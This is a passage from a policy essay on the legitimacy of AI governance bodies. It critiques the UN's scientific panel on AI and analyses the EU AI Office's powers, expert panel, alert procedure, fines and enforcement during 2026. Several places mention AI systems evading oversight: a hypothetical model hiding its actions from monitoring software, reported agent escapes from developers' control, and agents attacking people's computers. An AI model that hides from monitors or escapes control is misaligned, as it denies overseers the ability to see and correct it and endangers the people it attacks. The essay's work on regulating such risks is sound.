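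Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They also object to its use of evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on results from developers and organisations close to them. They ask why the report gives more attention to advanced models and catastrophic risk than to the harm existing systems cause, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. The question is fair even if the emphasis is right, because choosing which dangers to put first is partly a value judgement. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea itself.

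The UN's *FAQ* had already answered some of this. It says that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The AI panel's report adds that the staff who helped draft it answer to the panel on its content.

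If the UN follows these rules, governments have less control over the panel's text than Tucker and colleagues feared. The rules do much less to show that the panel is independent from industry. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member who worked on a chapter had a stake in its conclusions. Governments also did not settle how the panel should handle a conflict once a member has declared it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead.

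Tucker and colleagues propose published declarations of interests, a standing conflicts committee with recusal rules, pooled funding, and a record of how the panel handles disagreement. The panel could adopt several of these before its next annual report, which Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, says is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The FDA's experience suggests starting with the declarations, because researchers could compare committee members' votes with their interests only after the agency had published both.

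### The six questions for each method

| Question | Company surveys | FSC General Assembly | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The company | The FSC's own members, through its statutes | Governments, through the UN General Assembly |
| What did it know? | Participants' own opinions and experience, with little preparation | Members' knowledge of forestry, conservation and working conditions | Mostly expertise in AI, with some from other fields |
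| What could it inspect? | Statements from other participants, or prompts and answers the company selected | Mainly what members and staff bring to it | Existing research, with no right to test models or demand documents |
| Who could pay or dismiss its members? | The company decides whether to ask anyone again | Member organisations choose and pay their own delegates | Governments appoint members for three years, and three governments and a foundation help to fund the work |
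| Whom did it represent? | US adults who had heard of generative AI, or English readers in 19 countries | Organised interests, with equal votes for North and South | Nobody formally, though members come from 37 countries |
| Was its decision binding? | No | Yes, on the FSC's own rules | No |

### People abroad and people who never use AI

National samples represent foreigners worst. People in many countries use Anthropic's models, but only Americans took part in its exercise. OpenAI did better, although a third of its participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, and its English requirement excluded most of the world's people. The FSC guarantees half the votes to people in poorer countries, but only those who belong to an organisation that can afford to take part. The UN panel has the widest spread of nationalities, but a computer scientist from Kampala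 may know as little as one from California about living on benefits that an algorithm controls.

Anthropic's filter removed many people who never use AI, while the UN panel can study how AI affects them without their participation. An AI body with the FSC's structure could include them by giving a chamber to people subject to automated decisions, whether or not they chose to use the system. None of the three bodies currently gives such people a vote on an AI system.

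The bodies' powers also do not match the strength of their claims to represent the public. A random sample resembles the population more closely than a group of organisations or professors does, but only the FSC's organisations can make binding decisions. A legislature could change that by giving a randomly selected panel a binding vote on a narrow question, such as how much worse a certain harm is than a year's delay. It could recruit extra members from the groups most exposed to the harm, and have specialists with publicly disclosed interests estimate how likely the harm is.

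## The EU AI Office: a public authority with all four conditions on paper

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives a public authority binding powers over AI companies. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules on these models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, have it taken off the market and fine the developer. By early December it had confirmed using only its power to demand documents.

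### From voters to the AI Office

EU citizens elect the European Parliament, and their national governments sit in the Council. Parliament backed the Act in a resolution of 13 March 2024 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024), and the Council also had to agree before it became law. The Act made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI'*, Erman and Furendal (2023) call such a sequence a "chain of legitimacy". They compare the EU with Microsoft, whose principles for responsible AI sound much like the EU's and might even have more effect. But citizens can trace the EU's rules back to their own votes, while nobody outside Microsoft authorised the company's principles.

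Voters have only indirect influence over who becomes a commissioner, because national governments nominate the candidates and Parliament approves them. Under a definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the AI Office is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and any reference to the Office means the Commission. The people who decide what to do about a dangerous model therefore also handle trade and industrial policy.

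The AI Office has an institutional conflict of interest because it both promotes and regulates AI. In autumn 2026 it invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres, according to the European Commission. An office responsible for promoting AI may be slow to restrict it. The bias could also work against foreign developers, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A separate agency with no duty to promote the industry would face less of this pressure, though it would be less directly accountable to voters.

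### Four powers over developers

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that a developer has to keep, and anything else it needs to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. It must give its reasons and set a deadline.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. METR and Apollo get such access only if the developer agrees.

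Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article does not mention an evaluation as a condition for asking a developer to withdraw a model. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect good evidence.

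These articles speak of requests, but *Article 101* lets the Commission fine developers that refuse them. The maximum is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below

15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

For a larger company, the maximum fine equals about 11 days' sales (0.03 × 365). If its sales had tripled since the year used to calculate the fine, it would take in that much in less than four days. A developer might rather pay one such fine than withdraw its main product, though it would risk further action. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

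Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How an alert could lead to a restriction

A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, it can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Suppose that researchers find a model already on sale in Europe can hide its actions from the software that companies use to monitor it. The case could then proceed as follows:

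1. A panel member who is leading the work wants the developer's test results. If at least a third of the panel (20 members) agrees, she can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. The Office can refuse, for instance because it doubts that the panel would keep the data secure.
2. A simple majority of the panel (31 members) votes for an alert, which must state the facts and the reasons.
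3. The Commission informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and decides whether to look into the matter.
4. It requests information from the developer. If it wants to test the model, it consults the Board and may appoint panel members to help.
5. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission asks the developer to fix the fault or restrict the model. The developer can offer commitments of its own, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
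6. If the developer refuses to act, the Commission can start the procedure for a fine.

The panel can start this process but cannot force the Commission to continue it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, says alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the article itself says only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

None of the five articles sets a deadline for the Commission or provides for a temporary suspension like the one in the FRONTIER Act. In an emergency, the Commission would probably have to request a restriction without waiting for an evaluation and then defend that decision in court with incomplete evidence.

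### Who sits on the scientific panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the panel's rules. The European Commission chooses the members after an open call, for renewable terms of two years. It looks for technical expertise and for knowledge of fundamental rights and the sectors that use AI. At least four fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

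During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no such duty to publish declarations. The European rule allows people who used to work for developers to serve, which helps keep expertise on the panel.

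But the rule is less clear about members whose employers work with developers. The European Commission's list of members includes Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Both organisations agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Few people know more about such incidents than these two men, and the agreements do not suggest that either is biased, but each has a reason to want his organisation to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research centre, could keep them off tasks that concern OpenAI.

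An alert becomes harder to pass if members with conflicts stand aside, because the regulation's recitals require a majority of all the panel's members, not only of those who vote. If ten of the 60 members stood aside, 31 of the other 50 (62%) would have to agree.

The Commission can dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality. This gives members better protection than those on the US vaccine committee had, although the Commission could still decline to renew a member whose alerts it disliked.

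### Sixty experts and their workload

For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead member and two others, so the panel could staff 20 tasks at once. Most members also have jobs in academia. The AI Office has questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and training data alone, and would need its own engineers to follow up on their answers.

The rules on pay could also discourage alerts. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Members may therefore have to do the panel's most important work, raising dangers that the Office has missed, without pay. Paying for any alert that a majority approved would fix this cheaply, but it would give members a small financial reason to vote yes. Paying for the preparation, whatever the result of the vote, would avoid that problem.

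Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports the appointment of Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as the Office's lead scientific adviser. He is also on the panel's membership list. That should help the two bodies exchange technical knowledge, but it means one of the people who can vote to warn the Office also works on its behalf.

### The forum for outside interests

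A separate advisory forum brings in people with a stake in the rules. Its members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have a permanent role, as do standardisation bodies. The announcement does not include the number of seats for each group.

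*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members elected two co-chairs at the forum's second meeting, on 16 November. One, from the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, represents non-commercial views, and the other, from an AI analytics company, represents commercial ones. Both sides therefore help run the forum, but unlike the chambers of the Forest Stewardship Council, it can only advise. The groups that the Commission named did not include people subject to automated decisions, so these people depend on civil society organisations to speak for them.

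### Codes and standards

The Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the detail to other documents. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. The code is voluntary, but Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that does not sign it has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

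A developer can sign the code without following it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its tests found.

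For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act relies on technical standards from two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* objects that more than half the members of the responsible joint committee represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Taking part can be expensive, and outsiders see little of the work. The paper accepts that delegating technical questions to experts can be legitimate, as it is for central banks, but argues that the experts must be free from undue influence and open to a wide range of knowledge.

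The share of corporate members alone does not show that the standards are weak. Companies know how their systems work, and a committee without them might write tests that nobody could carry out. But a standard for acceptable error in hiring software also determines how many qualified applicants a company may wrongly reject. The applicants have at least as much at stake in that number as the software's maker, and they would find it much harder to spend years on a committee.

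Slow standard-setting can also delay the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. It postponed most rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those on systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Elected legislators made that decision, partly because private committees had missed their deadlines for writing the standards.

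### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

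On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission's legal power to evaluate models had already taken effect, but according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it was still building the secure facilities in which it wants to test the most advanced models itself.

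The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions on Friday 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

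Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX because it relied on Boeing to tell it what to inspect. But Boeing's employees knew about the faults in MCAS, whereas an AI developer may be unable to report what its monitoring has missed.

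The AI Office does have one advantage that the FAA lacked. Engineers and contractors can report problems to it anonymously, in any EU language, and stay anonymous while answering its questions. Boeing's delegated employees had to try to settle problems inside the company first. The public has a weaker channel. Help Net Security reports that the Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer, but people harmed by the model cannot use that route.

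In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it is sensible to ask questions before ordering a recall. But most of the incidents happened in the summer, and developers have released new models since. If a regulator needs six months to establish what happened, few people may still be using the models involved by the time it finishes.

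### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The companies may also have a legal defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Several of the attacks happened during internal tests, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them.

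Bloomberg's sources suggest one answer, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* similarly points out that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them. The defence seems weaker if the model was already on sale when the company tested it than if nobody outside the company had used it.

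If the exemption covers unreleased models, the Commission's strongest powers would apply only once a developer chose to sell the model. A company could then run a dangerous system internally for months, and people whose computers the system attacked would have to rely on other laws.

### The six questions: the law and the record

| Question | What the law provides | The record by early December 2026 |
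|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Parliament and the Council, through the AI Act | Lawyers dispute whether the mandate covers incidents in internal tests |
| What did it know? | Its own staff, a panel of 60 experts and others it can appoint | The panel has discussed the incidents, but the Commission said it lacked an overall picture |
| What could it inspect? | Documents, models and source code | It has received written answers and incident reports, and has announced no evaluation |
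| Who could pay or dismiss its members? | The Commission employs the Office's staff and appoints the panel, whose members may not work for AI providers | The Commission has published the members' interests, and some members' organisations work with OpenAI |
| Whom did it represent? | People in the EU, through Parliament and national governments | An advisory forum of organised interests has met twice |
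| Was its decision binding? | Yes, with fines and review by a court | Developers have had to answer questions, but the Commission has announced no restriction or fine |

### People outside the EU

A decision in Brussels can affect people outside the EU, because developers may prefer to sell one version of a model worldwide. Erman and Furendal mention the hope of a "Brussels effect", in which European rules set the standard for other countries. People in those countries would experience the benefits and drawbacks of the rules without having voted for anyone involved.

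The scientific panel has 11 members from outside the EU and its three partner countries. They come from eight countries, including the United States, China and Egypt, but none is listed as a national of India or of any country in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. American developers and their staff have no vote in the EU either, but unlike most of the world's users, they have a powerful government to speak for them.

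The Act also directs the Commission's attention to Europe by referring repeatedly to risks "at Union level". Suppose European customers had to wait while a developer fixed a model, but the fix would protect users worldwide. The harm it could prevent would be 100 times as bad as the delay, with a fifth of that harm falling in the EU. Customers would face the delay whether or not the model was dangerous, so if the Commission counted everyone, it would demand the fix when the chance of harm exceeded 1 ÷ 100 = 1%. If it counted only Europeans, the harm would be 20 times as bad as the delay and the threshold would be 1 ÷ 20 = 5%, so it would leave on sale a model with a 2% chance of causing the harm.

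International agreements could give people outside the EU a say, and Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing talks through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Until those talks succeed, the Commission could at least invite evidence from people abroad. The panel can already hold public hearings, and its rules do not limit them to Europeans.
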